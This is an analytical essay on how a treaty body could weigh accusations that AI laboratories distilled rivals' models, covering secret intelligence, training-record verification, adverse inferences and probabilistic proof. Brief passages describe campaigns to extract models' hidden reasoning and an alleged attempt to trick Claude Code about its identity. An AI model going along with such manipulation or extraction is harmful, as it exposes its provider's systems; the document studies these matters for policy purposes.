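Disproving the documents did not settle whether Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The British government said it had separate intelligence that Iraq had done so, and an official British review called the claim well founded in 2004, after the war had begun on 20 March 2003. Britain did not publish that intelligence, so outsiders could not test it as the IAEA had tested the letters.

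### Documents that Iran could not keep

In 2005, American officials showed material to the IAEA that they said came from a laptop taken out of Iran. The material described work on converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning a missile's nose to carry what appeared to be a nuclear warhead. The agency called these activities the "alleged studies".

The IAEA showed Iran some of the evidence but could not hand much of it over. In May 2008 it reported that it had received much of the information only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. It had seen other documents but did not possess them. Iran answered with a 117-page rebuttal, called the material fabricated and objected that it bore no classification markings. It also complained that it was being asked to disprove documents it had not received. ElBaradei urged the states that supplied the material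 to let him share it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency looked for other evidence to corroborate the intelligence it had received on Iran. In November 2011 it reported that more than ten states had provided information, and that it had also used satellite images, information from Iran and its own interviews with members of a nuclear supply network. Iran had confirmed some of the facts, such as names and organisations, but denied any nuclear purpose. The agency judged the information "overall, credible". In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills.

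It took ten years to get from the laptop to that conclusion. Secrecy was one reason and Iran's refusal to give access to people and sites was another, but the secrecy gave Iran a reasonable complaint with which to defend that refusal. A laboratory accused on the basis of an intercepted training plan could make the same complaint. Its partial admissions might be more useful than its denials, as Iran's were. If Moonshot confirmed that a named dataset existed but said it contained only its own engineers' work, inspectors would know what to ask for.

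### The building at Dair Alzour

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, when it shared photographs that it said came from inside the building and showed a nearly finished nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building.

American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, although they believed it was. A single confidence rating for the whole accusation would have hidden that difference. An agency that accuses a laboratory should likewise grade its claims about access separately from its claims about training.

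IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and took samples that contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this improbable. The agency also studied satellite images, the building's dimensions and the site's capacity to pump cooling water. Syria refused a return visit and access to three other locations. In May 2011 the agency reported, without giving a percentage, that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

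The evidence against Syria was enough for a political decision in June 2011, when the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action. The finding had a firmer basis than American photographs because the inspectors had used intelligence to decide where to look and then collected samples themselves.

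The equivalent in a distillation case would be a tip that names a training run or a set of files, which inspectors could then examine. Delay could be even more damaging than in the Syrian case, because a laboratory can delete a dataset faster than Syria could clear a building. The treaty should require the accuser to share such a tip promptly and the accused state to preserve the relevant records as soon as the treaty body notifies it.

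### Four ways to handle secret evidence

Some evidence will remain secret however hard the treaty body presses for disclosure. Suppose the NSA has intercepted a message in which a manager at a Chinese laboratory tells an engineer to add "the distilled set" to a training run. The message could be the missing proof that Claude's outputs entered training, but publishing it would reveal to the laboratory which of its channels was insecure.

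Assessors could read a classified message in a secure room and question the analysts who obtained it. They could check the date, the translation and whether the analysts had considered other meanings. International courts have considered similar arrangements. In 1997 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that a single judge could examine a state's sensitive documents in a closed session without the other side present.

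The accused laboratory could not offer an explanation. For example, "the distilled set" might contain answers from the laboratory's own larger model. Training on such answers is ordinary practice, but an assessor might not think to ask where they came from. The accuser would also choose which messages to show, and might insist on approving the assessors who saw them.

The treaty body would have to be careful about the promises it made to obtain such evidence. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court collected more than 200 documents under confidentiality agreements for the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. Some might have helped his defence, but the prosecutors could not show them to him or even to the judges. The judges halted the case in June 2008, before the trial opened, and let it resume only in November, after the suppliers agreed to let the judges see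 the documents.

**Security-cleared advocates.** Britain created special advocates in 1997 for cases in which the government wants to deport someone on the basis of secret intelligence. The advocate argues for the person but, after seeing the secret material, may not discuss the case with them without permission. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this could be fair only if the person knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. It found a violation where the disclosed case consisted of general assertions and the decision rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret material.

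An advocate could challenge the NSA's reading of the message but could not ask the engineer what "the distilled set" was. Choosing the advocate would also be difficult, because Washington would not clear a lawyer Beijing appointed and Beijing would not trust one Washington picked. The treaty could create a list of lawyers from neutral states, let each party strike names before any dispute, and let the accused state choose from the rest. The advocate could put questions to the laboratory after a neutral official had checked that the wording would not expose the source.

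The accuser could give the accused state a redacted summary of the message. American criminal courts allow this under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 if the summary leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would. A summary stating only that "a manager approved the use of distilled data" would fail that test. One that gave the month, the student version and the approximate size of the dataset would let the laboratory look for the run and open its records. Each added detail would also make the source easier to identify, and the laboratory might work out which conversation the NSA had heard.

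Since the accuser would write the summary, the assessors would have to compare it with the original. If the accuser refused to show them the original, the treaty could follow the 2013 Kadi judgment of the European Union's Court of Justice. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, over alleged links to terrorism. The Court held that judges must rely only on what the authorities disclose to them, and that evidence must support at least one sufficiently specific reason for the freeze. Kadi won because he denied the EU's reasons and the EU had produced no evidence to support them.

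The treaty body could exclude any evidence that both states had not seen. Both sides could then contest all the evidence, and an accuser would have a strong incentive to turn its intelligence into something it could disclose, such as a behavioural test. But some true accusations would fail. The state with the best intelligence would also lose most from the rule, so the United States might refuse to join a treaty that contained it.

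The best way to handle secret intelligence depends on the stage of the case. Having assessors read it in confidence seems sufficient to justify an inspection, because the inspection will produce evidence that both states can see. Before a formal finding, the accused state should receive at least a specific summary of every fact against it, and an advocate should test the original intelligence. No element of the violation should rest solely or decisively on secret material.

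## How the accused state can answer

A state accused of distillation can dispute the rule, demand the evidence, offer its own records or refuse to take part. If China argued only that distillation is lawful, it would leave the factual allegations unanswered, and if it opened a laboratory's records too early, it might supply the proof the accuser lacked. The treaty should let a state argue in the alternative, so that "our companies did not do this, and it would have been lawful if they had" does not count as an admission.

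### Disputing the rule

The simplest legal defence is that the conduct predates the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally bind a state for acts completed before it entered into force for that state. None of the campaigns reported so far could therefore violate a distillation treaty signed later. If a laboratory collected Claude's answers in 2026 and trained on them after the treaty took effect, a ban on training would apply, but a ban on collecting outputs would not.

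A state can also argue that the accuser's own companies distil. The best evidence for this is Elon Musk's testimony at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI, Musk's AI company, had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied that AI companies generally distil one another and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, according to the New York Times account that TechRound cites. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also reported the admission.

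Musk made the admission in court and against his own company's interest, so assessors could give it considerable weight. But his reported answers include no models, dates or amounts. He also told the court that using other AIs "to validate your AI" was standard practice, and checking a model against a rival is different from training on the rival's answers. The admission would not show a treaty violation by the United States either, because a ban on training with the outputs of "another Party's providers" would not cover xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs. Both companies are American.

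China's commerce ministry has made a claim that fits such a ban better. Chen and Li report that in July 2026 it said many American companies had distilled Chinese models in their research, development and training. They criticise the American advisory for providing no evidence, but they name no American company when they report the ministry's claim. They mention that nearly 200 American startups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, which shows only that the startups use those models. Even proof that a company had trained on a Chinese model's outputs might not be enough, since DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows distillation, so China would need to identify a model whose terms forbade it.

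An accused state can argue that its accuser tolerated the same conduct by its own companies, but this does not bear on whether MiniMax or Moonshot did what Anthropic alleges. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg faced a similar argument when it tried the German admiral Karl Dönitz, partly for how his submarines had sunk ships. In written answers to Dönitz's lawyer, the American admiral Chester Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the first day of the war there. In 1946 the tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the rules anyway, but did not base any of his sentence on those breaches. A treaty body could likewise find a violation but impose a lighter sanction, or none, because the accuser had tolerated the same conduct.

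The accused state should be able to file its own complaint instead of pleading for leniency. The same assessors should hear it under the same standard of proof and disclosure rules. If an American provider must open its logs to neutral examiners, so must a Chinese provider that accuses an American startup.

Musk's testimony could affect the factual dispute in one narrow way. The US agencies list Grok 4, an xAI model, among DeepSeek's teachers. If Grok learned partly from OpenAI's models, a Chinese model that resembles ChatGPT might have picked up the resemblance from Grok. The accuser would then have named the wrong teacher, but distilling Grok without permission would also violate the ban.

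### Demanding the evidence

The accuser should have to name the student model and its version, the teacher model, the period of the alleged exchanges, and the element of the allegation that each piece of evidence supports. The accused state should then be able to question the analysts who tied the accounts to the laboratory, bring its own experts, and have enough time to do both.

These rights also help the accuser, by making a finding more persuasive. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, much of the evidence came from trials at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2007) said that in general it could give no weight to the prosecutor's decision to include a charge, or to the judges' rulings before the final judgment. It treated facts established after a full trial as "highly persuasive", because by then the accused had been able to use counsel, call and question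 witnesses, and study the prosecution's evidence.

The case of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik shows how much a full hearing can change. In August 2005, after the prosecution had presented its evidence, the judges refused to dismiss the genocide charge against him, ruling only that the evidence could support a conviction if they accepted it. They acquitted him of that charge in September 2006, after hearing the whole case. An advisory that the agencies wrote without hearing from DeepSeek is closer to the prosecutor's charge than to either ruling.

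Prosecutors at the Yugoslav tribunal also had to hand over material that might clear the accused, and this may be the most important protection to copy. In a distillation case, it would include behavioural tests that found no sign of distillation and any early analysis in which the provider attributed the traffic to a different laboratory. An accused state would rarely learn of such material unless the treaty required the accuser to disclose it.

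The accused state can also point to claims the accuser did not make. The ICJ thought a prosecutor's decision not to charge genocide might be significant, even though a decision to charge it was not. China could similarly point out that the agencies claimed only that its government was likely aware of the distillation, and that Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had no evidence of the government coordinating the campaigns.

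A state could abuse these rights by requesting every log and then complaining about each delay. The assessors should therefore decide which requests are reasonable, and the state should have to explain how each request would help it answer a particular allegation.

### DeepSeek's account of its data

DeepSeek put part of its answer through peer review, in a paper on R1 that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through this process. The *Nature* paper attributes R1's reasoning ability mainly to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. If that is right, DeepSeek did not need another company's reasoning to teach R1 to reason.

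In its exchange with the referees, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3 Base, the model it built R1 from, had trained on web pages that contained AI-generated text. According to GMT8 Press, DeepSeek also says in the paper's supplement that the base model's data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no OpenAI outputs added on purpose.

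The paper gives assessors a specific denial and an explanation that other laboratories can try to reproduce. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed it, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Another referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested to him that it probably did not need them. That is evidence that DeepSeek did not need to distil, which is weaker than evidence that it did not do so.

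R1 could owe some of its ability to OpenAI's models even if every statement in DeepSeek's paper is true, because R1 was built on V3 Base. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains why reinforcement learning needs a good starting point. If the correct answer is already among a model's 15 or so most probable answers, rewards can move it to the top. V3 Base may have been good at guessing partly because its training data included other models' answers from the web.

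Outsiders cannot check the denial because DeepSeek has not published the training data. The paper's referees could question the method and try the finished model, but they did not audit the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects that the paper is opaque about its training data and that its results are hard to reproduce.

The denial is also narrow. It concerns reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, so it does not address the allegation that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers. R1 came out in January 2025, so the paper cannot cover what DeepSeek is accused of doing in July 2026. The denial's legal value would depend on the treaty's wording. If a treaty required states to declare only outputs that a developer knowingly collected, a truthful statement that DeepSeek added none on purpose would be a complete defence. The same statement would be an admission if states had to declare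 any AI-generated text in the data.

### What training records could prove

Inspectors with access to a laboratory's records could check claims that DeepSeek's referees had to take on trust. If the accuser said that MiniMax had trained a particular version of M2 on Claude's programming answers, MiniMax could show inspectors the files it used for that version, the source of each file, the training code and the log of the run. If the records showed that the run finished before the alleged exchanges began, the case might end immediately.

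Inspectors could also compare the number of tokens in the training log with the number in the declared files. If the log records 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, the run used about 8.8 billion tokens. If the declared files contain only 8 billion and the model saw each file once, MiniMax has to explain where the other 0.8 billion came from.

A dishonest laboratory could invent a list of files with the right total. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a three-part method for making such a list checkable, called proof of training data.

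**Fixing the data in advance.** Before training, the laboratory calculates a hash of each example, adds a number of its choice, and hashes the whole collection again. The result is the seed, a value from which software generates the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it will see the examples. If d₁ to dₐ are the examples, r the chosen number and H the hash function, the seed is

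s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Changing one character in one example would change the seed, and with it the starting parameters and the order of the examples. If a laboratory replaced Claude's answers with its engineers' work after training, the new order would not match the one used in training.

**Checking for memorization.** The laboratory saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, at regular intervals during training. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar unseen text, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the laboratory says it used a file between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, the model's error on that file, relative to its error on unseen text, should drop at the fifth checkpoint and not at the second or ninth. Inspectors can test this on 1% of the data, using about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

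Inspectors can replay part of the training. They load one checkpoint, train it on the data that the laboratory declared for the next segment, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. They cannot expect an exact match, because chips introduce small random differences. A laboratory could hide some cheating within these differences, so later work has tried to eliminate them. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh controlled the rounding of intermediate results and replicated training exactly on three kinds of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had only 117 million parameters.

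Choi and colleagues tested their checks by trying to cheat them in several ways, using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters trained in 18 segments. When they joined checkpoints from two separate runs, the model showed no memorization of the earlier segments. When they invented intermediate checkpoints by averaging real ones, those also failed the memorization test.

Undeclared data, which is the problem in a distillation case, was harder to find because the memory test can examine only the text that the laboratory declares. The researchers secretly added data to one segment, either 5% more from a different source or 50% more from the same one. The parameters moved unusually far during that segment, so the researchers knew to replay it, and the replay confirmed the discrepancy. But a laboratory could hide the unusual movement by leaving out some declared data at the same time. The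 researchers also concede that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

The inspectors' chance of replaying a segment that contains extra data therefore depends heavily on how many segments contain it. If a laboratory hid Claude's answers in nine of the 18 segments and the inspectors replayed three at random, they would choose at least one of the nine about 90% of the time. If the answers were all in one segment, the chance would be 17%. Replaying three segments would take a sixth of the original computing, which is affordable for a small student model but very expensive for a large one.

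The method has two further weaknesses in distillation cases. It does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training and the laboratory cannot hash that data beforehand. It therefore cannot cover a case in which Claude graded a student model's attempts. The method also proves which text a laboratory used, but not who wrote it. A laboratory could honestly commit to a file called "reasoning examples" that consisted entirely of Claude's answers.

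Inspectors would need another test to recognise those answers, and it would work much better on the training file than on the finished model. In the earlier watermark example, strong evidence required about 20,000 tokens of the student's writing. A thousand tokens from the file would provide slightly stronger evidence, because they would be the teacher's own words.

#### When nothing was committed in time

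A laboratory cannot create this proof after someone accuses it. If it trained with an ordinary seed, it can still hand over data, code and checkpoints, but inspectors cannot rule out that it invented the training history. The crudest way to do this is to claim that training started from parameters already close to the finished model. Inspectors could replay that run successfully without learning where those parameters came from. A laboratory might also have deleted its early checkpoints simply to save storage.

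Every model trained before a treaty would have this problem unless its developer had used such a scheme voluntarily. Ordinary business records, such as invoices from a data vendor, messages between engineers and backups held by an outside cloud company, would still help a laboratory that had nothing better. These records predate the accusation, and a dishonest laboratory would have to forge them consistently. For new models, the treaty could require developers to deposit the hash of each training set with the treaty body before using it. The body would learn nothing about the contents unless a dispute arose.

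### Why absence is hard to prove

Even complete records may not show that a model was not distilled from Claude. Inspectors can open every declared file, but a laboratory would not declare a file it wanted to hide. Computing logs can reveal a missing file only if the logs are complete, and a short training run on a few chips is easy to leave out.

Copied material can also be present without looking copied, for instance if the laboratory's own model rewrote it or if the files contain only Claude's grades.

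The laboratory may not know that it trained on another model's outputs. Suppose it pays 500 people to write example answers and 20 of them secretly paste in answers from Claude. Its records would truthfully list all the answers as purchased from human writers, and its engineers could sign a sworn denial in good faith.

The treaty should ask an accused state to respond to a specific allegation, such as that a named model version trained on answers obtained through certain accounts in a certain month. It should never require the state to prove that its companies did not distil. MiniMax could respond to such an allegation by showing what the version did train on, with dates, and by letting inspectors search those files for the answers. Assessors should expect the response to be about as detailed as the accusation. If the accuser says only that a company distilled "at industrial scale", a general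 denial is reasonable.

### Refusing to answer

An accused state may decide that it is safer to stay silent than to disclose evidence. Assessors then have to consider whether to draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the withheld evidence would have hurt the state's case.

In the leading trade case, Brazil complained that Canada's Export Development Corporation was subsidising Canadian makers of regional jets through cheap financing for their customers. The panel hearing the dispute asked Canada for the terms of one deal, with the American airline group ASA Holdings. Canada refused, saying that Brazil had not yet made a prima facie case and that the panel's procedures did not adequately protect confidential business information.

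In *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected both of Canada's reasons for withholding information from the panel. The panel might need the information to decide whether Brazil had made a prima facie case, and Canada could not decide that for itself. Canada's complaint about confidentiality was weak because it had proposed most of the protective procedures and then asked the Appellate Body to use the same ones. States had a duty to answer such requests "promptly and fully", since otherwise an accused state could control the investigation by withholding the facts.

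Brazil still lost on this point. The panel had declined to infer that the financing was a subsidy, because Brazil had not tried to show that ASA had paid less than the market rate. The Appellate Body said it "might well have concluded" that the hidden terms would have hurt Canada's case, but it found no legal error by the panel. It left the claim "not proven" and noted that Brazil could bring another complaint. Brazil did so in 2001, and a new panel ruled partly in its favour the following year.

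An adverse inference is a conclusion that assessors may draw if the facts, including the accused state's refusal to provide evidence, reasonably support it. The Appellate Body stressed that it is not a punishment. An accuser therefore needs some evidence on each element before it can benefit from a refusal. If Anthropic's logs showed that Moonshot had collected millions of reasoning traces and China refused to let anyone see the training records, assessors could reasonably infer that Moonshot had trained on the traces. The refusal would not make up for a lack of any evidence that the exchanges took place.

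#### Serbia's blacked-out records

The ICJ was more cautious in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. Bosnia wanted to use the records of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, which it thought would show how closely Belgrade had controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia produced copies with passages blacked out, saying that the Council had classified the documents as a military secret and that the government had protected them on national security grounds. Bosnia asked the Court to order full copies and argued that Serbia's refusal to provide them should shift the burden of proof on attribution to Serbia.

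The ICJ did neither. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the Yugoslav tribunal. It said only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions from the refusal. It drew no conclusion from the blacked-out passages, and found that the killings at Srebrenica were not Serbia's acts. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, gave the same account of the Court's reasoning in *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, an article from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting.

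The Court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh (2007), dissented. He thought it reasonable to expect the passages to shed light on the central questions of intent and attribution. The Court's Statute gave it the power to call for documents and required it to take formal note of any refusal, but it had noted only Bosnia's suggestion. In his view, a refusal should either shift the burden of proof or give the other side more freedom to rely on inference, as Britain was allowed to do in the *Corfu Channel* case.

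Al-Khasawneh has the better argument on procedure. Plenty of other evidence does not make up for missing the records most likely to settle the disputed point. But shifting the burden would go too far for a distillation treaty, because a state would then lose whenever it protected a genuine secret and could not prove a negative. Drawing an inference from a refusal is more proportionate. The assessors should first formally request the document, explain why it matters, and warn the state what they may conclude if it refuses. *Canada – Aircraft* recommends a similar warning.

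A state can go further and boycott the whole case. When one side does not appear, the ICJ's Statute requires the Court to satisfy itself that the other side's claim is well founded in fact and law. The United States withdrew from *Nicaragua* before the hearings on the merits, and the Court still declined to attribute the contras' abuses to it. The same rule would protect China if it stayed away, but nobody would be there to explain an ambiguous file or challenge a weak test.

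### Trade secrets and limited access

Training data is one of a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and Choi and colleagues assume that inspectors may see all of it, along with the model's parameters and code. A Chinese laboratory would have good reason to refuse if the inspection team included former OpenAI engineers, or if the team asked for every model in order to investigate one. *Canada – Aircraft* suggests that secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a narrow request when the treaty body offers adequate protection for confidential information. A state that refuses should at least have to propose another way to answer the question.

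Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. During an inspection that another state has demanded, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random, and restrict the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present. Under this system, called managed access, inspectors can learn that a factory does not contain sarin without learning how it makes its commercial products.

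A distillation inspection could work in a similar way, on the laboratory's own premises:

- The laboratory hides details that the accusation does not concern, such as the model's design and the amounts of other data in its mixture.
- Inspectors choose at random which parts of the training set to examine, after the laboratory has deposited a hash of the whole set.
- A program that both states have inspected searches those parts for the teacher's watermark and for runs of 15 words that match the provider's logs. The logs enter the building only as hashes, so neither company reads the other's text.
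- The inspectors receive the number of matches, and may open a few matching examples to see whether they are common phrases or copied answers.

To interpret the number of matches, inspectors would run the same search with logs from customers nobody has accused. If those logs produced almost as many matches, the overlap would probably come from textbooks and web pages that everyone uses.

Sampling would work well if the laboratory had left the file in place. Suppose Claude's answers made up 1.5% of the examples, roughly the share that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had in a typical post-training set. A random sample of 300 examples would then include at least one of Claude's answers about 99% of the time. Sampling would fail if the laboratory had removed the file, because a dataset leaves no traces in drains and walls as chemicals do. Limited access therefore works best with hashes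 deposited before the dispute. Limited access is also politically untested, because no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Offering limited access also makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose the assessors think guilt and innocence equally likely, and the treaty offers only full access to a laboratory's secrets. Perhaps 90% of guilty states would refuse, but so would 60% of innocent ones, so a refusal would raise the probability of guilt only to 60%. If the treaty offered limited access instead, perhaps 80% of guilty states would still refuse but only 10% of innocent ones, and a refusal would raise the probability to about 89%. These refusal rates are invented. A government might refuse even limited access because it objects to foreign inspectors on principle, so assessors should ask whether it has accepted comparable inspections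 under other treaties.

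## Combining the evidence and wording the finding

After the accused state answers or refuses to answer, the assessors have to combine the logs, tests, intelligence and explanations into one decision. They can estimate how probable the charge was before any of this evidence, then adjust the estimate for each item. The case below and its numbers are invented.

### From separate items to a probability

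Suppose the assessors accept that a laboratory collected a teacher model's outputs, and want to know whether it trained a model on them. They start with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The provider's logs show a pattern of requests that 60% of distilling laboratories would send, but only 6% of laboratories that use the teacher for comparison or programming. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 10 to 4, or 71%. Neutral testers then run a behavioural test that flags 50% of models trained on the teacher's outputs and 10% of other models. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds to 50 to 4, or 93%.

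A negative result would have lowered the probability from 71% to 58%. A model that was distilled as alleged tests negative 50% of the time and one that was not does so 90% of the time, a ratio of 0.56.

The starting figure matters a great deal when there is little evidence, and less as evidence accumulates:

| Starting probability | After the logs | After the logs and a positive test |
|---|---|---|
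| 5% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 71% | 93% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% |

Assessors might base the starting figure on the share of comparable laboratories that train on competitors' outputs, but that share would depend on whether they looked at all AI laboratories, Chinese laboratories, or laboratories that use resellers. This is the reference class problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* includes among the challenges to using probability theory in legal proof. The starting figure must also exclude any evidence that assessors will weigh later. An assessor who starts at 50% because Anthropic has accused the laboratory, and then adds Anthropic's logs, counts Anthropic's evidence twice.

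The likelihood ratios are uncertain too. If the ratio is between 5 and 20 for the logs and between 3 and 8 for the test, a starting probability of 20% rises to between 79% and 98%, all above the illustrative 75% threshold for a formal finding. The logs alone would raise it to between 56% and 83%, so whether they met the threshold would depend on which estimate the assessors chose.

A high probability of guilt is not always enough to support a finding. Suppose a provider proves that 80% of a reseller's customers are distilling. Without other evidence, each customer is 80% likely to be guilty, but the provider can't show which ones are. *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) discusses a similar puzzle, the gatecrasher paradox. In the usual version, an organiser sues one person for attending an event without paying, and the only evidence is that most of the people there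 hadn't paid. Assessors should require some evidence about the accused laboratory itself, however high the probability.

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the allegation is true with how probable it is if the allegation is false, and accusers often address only the first. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning as "consistent with adversarial distillation". This means that a distiller might well have made such attempts, but it doesn't tell assessors how often someone else would. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that independent security researchers were testing a way to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, when OpenAI saw the earliest activity. The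 Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. A few researchers could hardly explain that spike, so it is much better evidence of distillation than the activity at the start of the month.

### When two reports rest on one source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the later item would be equally informative to someone who already knew the earlier one. The ratio that assessors need for a second item, E₂, after a first item, E₁, is

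P(E₂ | trained, E₁) / P(E₂ | did not train, E₁)

Suppose that instead of the behavioural test the accuser submits a government report, which by itself would have a ratio of 5. If the agency copied its conclusion from the provider's analysis of the logs, then given the logs it would have written the same report whether the laboratory was guilty or innocent. The report's ratio given the logs is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 71%. This falls short of a 75% threshold, which an independent report would have met.

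If an agency is as likely to have copied an accusation as to have checked it, its report loses most of its value as evidence. An agency that checked for itself would publish 90% of true accusations and 18% of false ones, which gives the ratio of 5, while one that copied would publish them all. With an even chance of each, the agency would publish 95% of true accusations and 59% of false ones, a ratio of only 1.6. Its report would then raise the probability that the accusation is true from 71% to about 80%, rather than to 93%.

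When the White House accused Chinese firms in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar charges earlier that year, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted. This timing is consistent with the government repeating the companies' claims but doesn't prove that it did, since it may have been investigating for months.

The September advisory contains details that may come from different sources. NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. Anthropic could have seen those attempts in its own logs and told the agencies. The agencies also say the Chinese companies have frameworks for checking the quality of the answers they collect, to detect whether a provider has degraded them. A laboratory would run such checks on its own computers, where a provider could not see them, so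 this claim may come from an informant or an intercept. A provider could also have guessed at the checks after repeatedly receiving the same control questions.

The assessors should ask the agencies who first observed each fact, and when. They should then group the evidence by origin and give each group one ratio, however many documents repeat it. The Associated Press reported that the advisory contains more detail than earlier American accusations, but a long report from one origin still counts as one item.

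Press coverage can also make one source look like several. In October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The Indian Express article *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* and reports in other outlets repeated the story, but all of them depend on the same unnamed "people with direct knowledge". Those people are new witnesses if they work at the Chinese laboratories, but if they work at OpenAI, their account may just repeat OpenAI's existing evidence.

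The Moonshot case is the best candidate for independent evidence, because two providers reported seeing the activity on their own systems. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and tied a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot, though it could not tell whether all the operators were a single actor. Assessors would still need to confirm that OpenAI did not start its search from Anthropic's list.

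OpenAI has also passed its findings to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so a later government statement about Moonshot might only repeat OpenAI's evidence.

### A charge with several elements

The 93% in the invented case is the probability of only one element of a violation, that the laboratory trained on the outputs. Suppose the laboratory shows that its programmers sent some of the requests for ordinary work, and the assessors lower this estimate to 85%. The 85% assumes that the laboratory obtained the outputs, and the assessors put the probability of that at 95%. If the laboratory both obtained the outputs and trained on them, the assessors think there is a 60% probability that the state is responsible. The clause sets no numerical threshold, so no particular amount has to be proved.

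The probability of the whole charge is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60, or 48%. Each element is more probable than not, but the charge is slightly more likely to be false than true. Each figure already takes the earlier elements as given, so the calculation avoids the objection some lawyers raise, that multiplication treats related facts as independent.

A claim can fall short of the standard of proof as a whole even when each of its elements meets it, which legal scholars call the conjunction problem. Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, describe a negligence claim with three elements, each proved to a probability of 0.6. The plaintiff wins if the jury considers the elements separately, although the claim's overall probability is 0.216, but loses if the jury considers the claim as a whole, despite having proved every element. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*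 gives an example with two elements, proved to 0.70 and 0.60, in which American law would let the plaintiff win although the product is 0.42.

#### The case for judging each element

One defence of the American rule rejects the multiplication. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* argues that a court's finding is a degree of truth, unlike the chance of winning a lottery, and that a whole claim is as likely as its least likely element. The idea works well for vague descriptions. If a man is tall to degree 0.8 and old to degree 0.6, we can reasonably call him "tall and old" to degree 0.6. By this rule, the invented charge is 60% likely and passes.

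But a laboratory either trained on Claude's outputs or it didn't, and the assessors are unsure which. If 100 cases had these probabilities, about 48 of the accused states would have committed the violation. A body that applied the least-likely-element rule would find against all 100, and about 52 of those findings would be wrong.

The better argument for judging each element separately is practical. To reach 75% for the whole charge, an accuser with three equally strong elements would need about 91% for each. With five, it would need about 94%, which is close to what commentators usually mean by the criminal standard. A treaty that applied "clear and convincing" to the whole charge might therefore almost never produce a finding. Judging each element is also easier to explain, because the accused state learns exactly which fact the accuser failed to prove.

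A related approach compares complete explanations. The invented evidence leaves four:

| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| The laboratory obtained the outputs, trained on them, and the state is responsible | 48% |
| The laboratory obtained the outputs and trained on them, but the state is not responsible | 32% |
| The laboratory obtained the outputs but did not train on them | 14% |
| The laboratory did not obtain the outputs | 5% |

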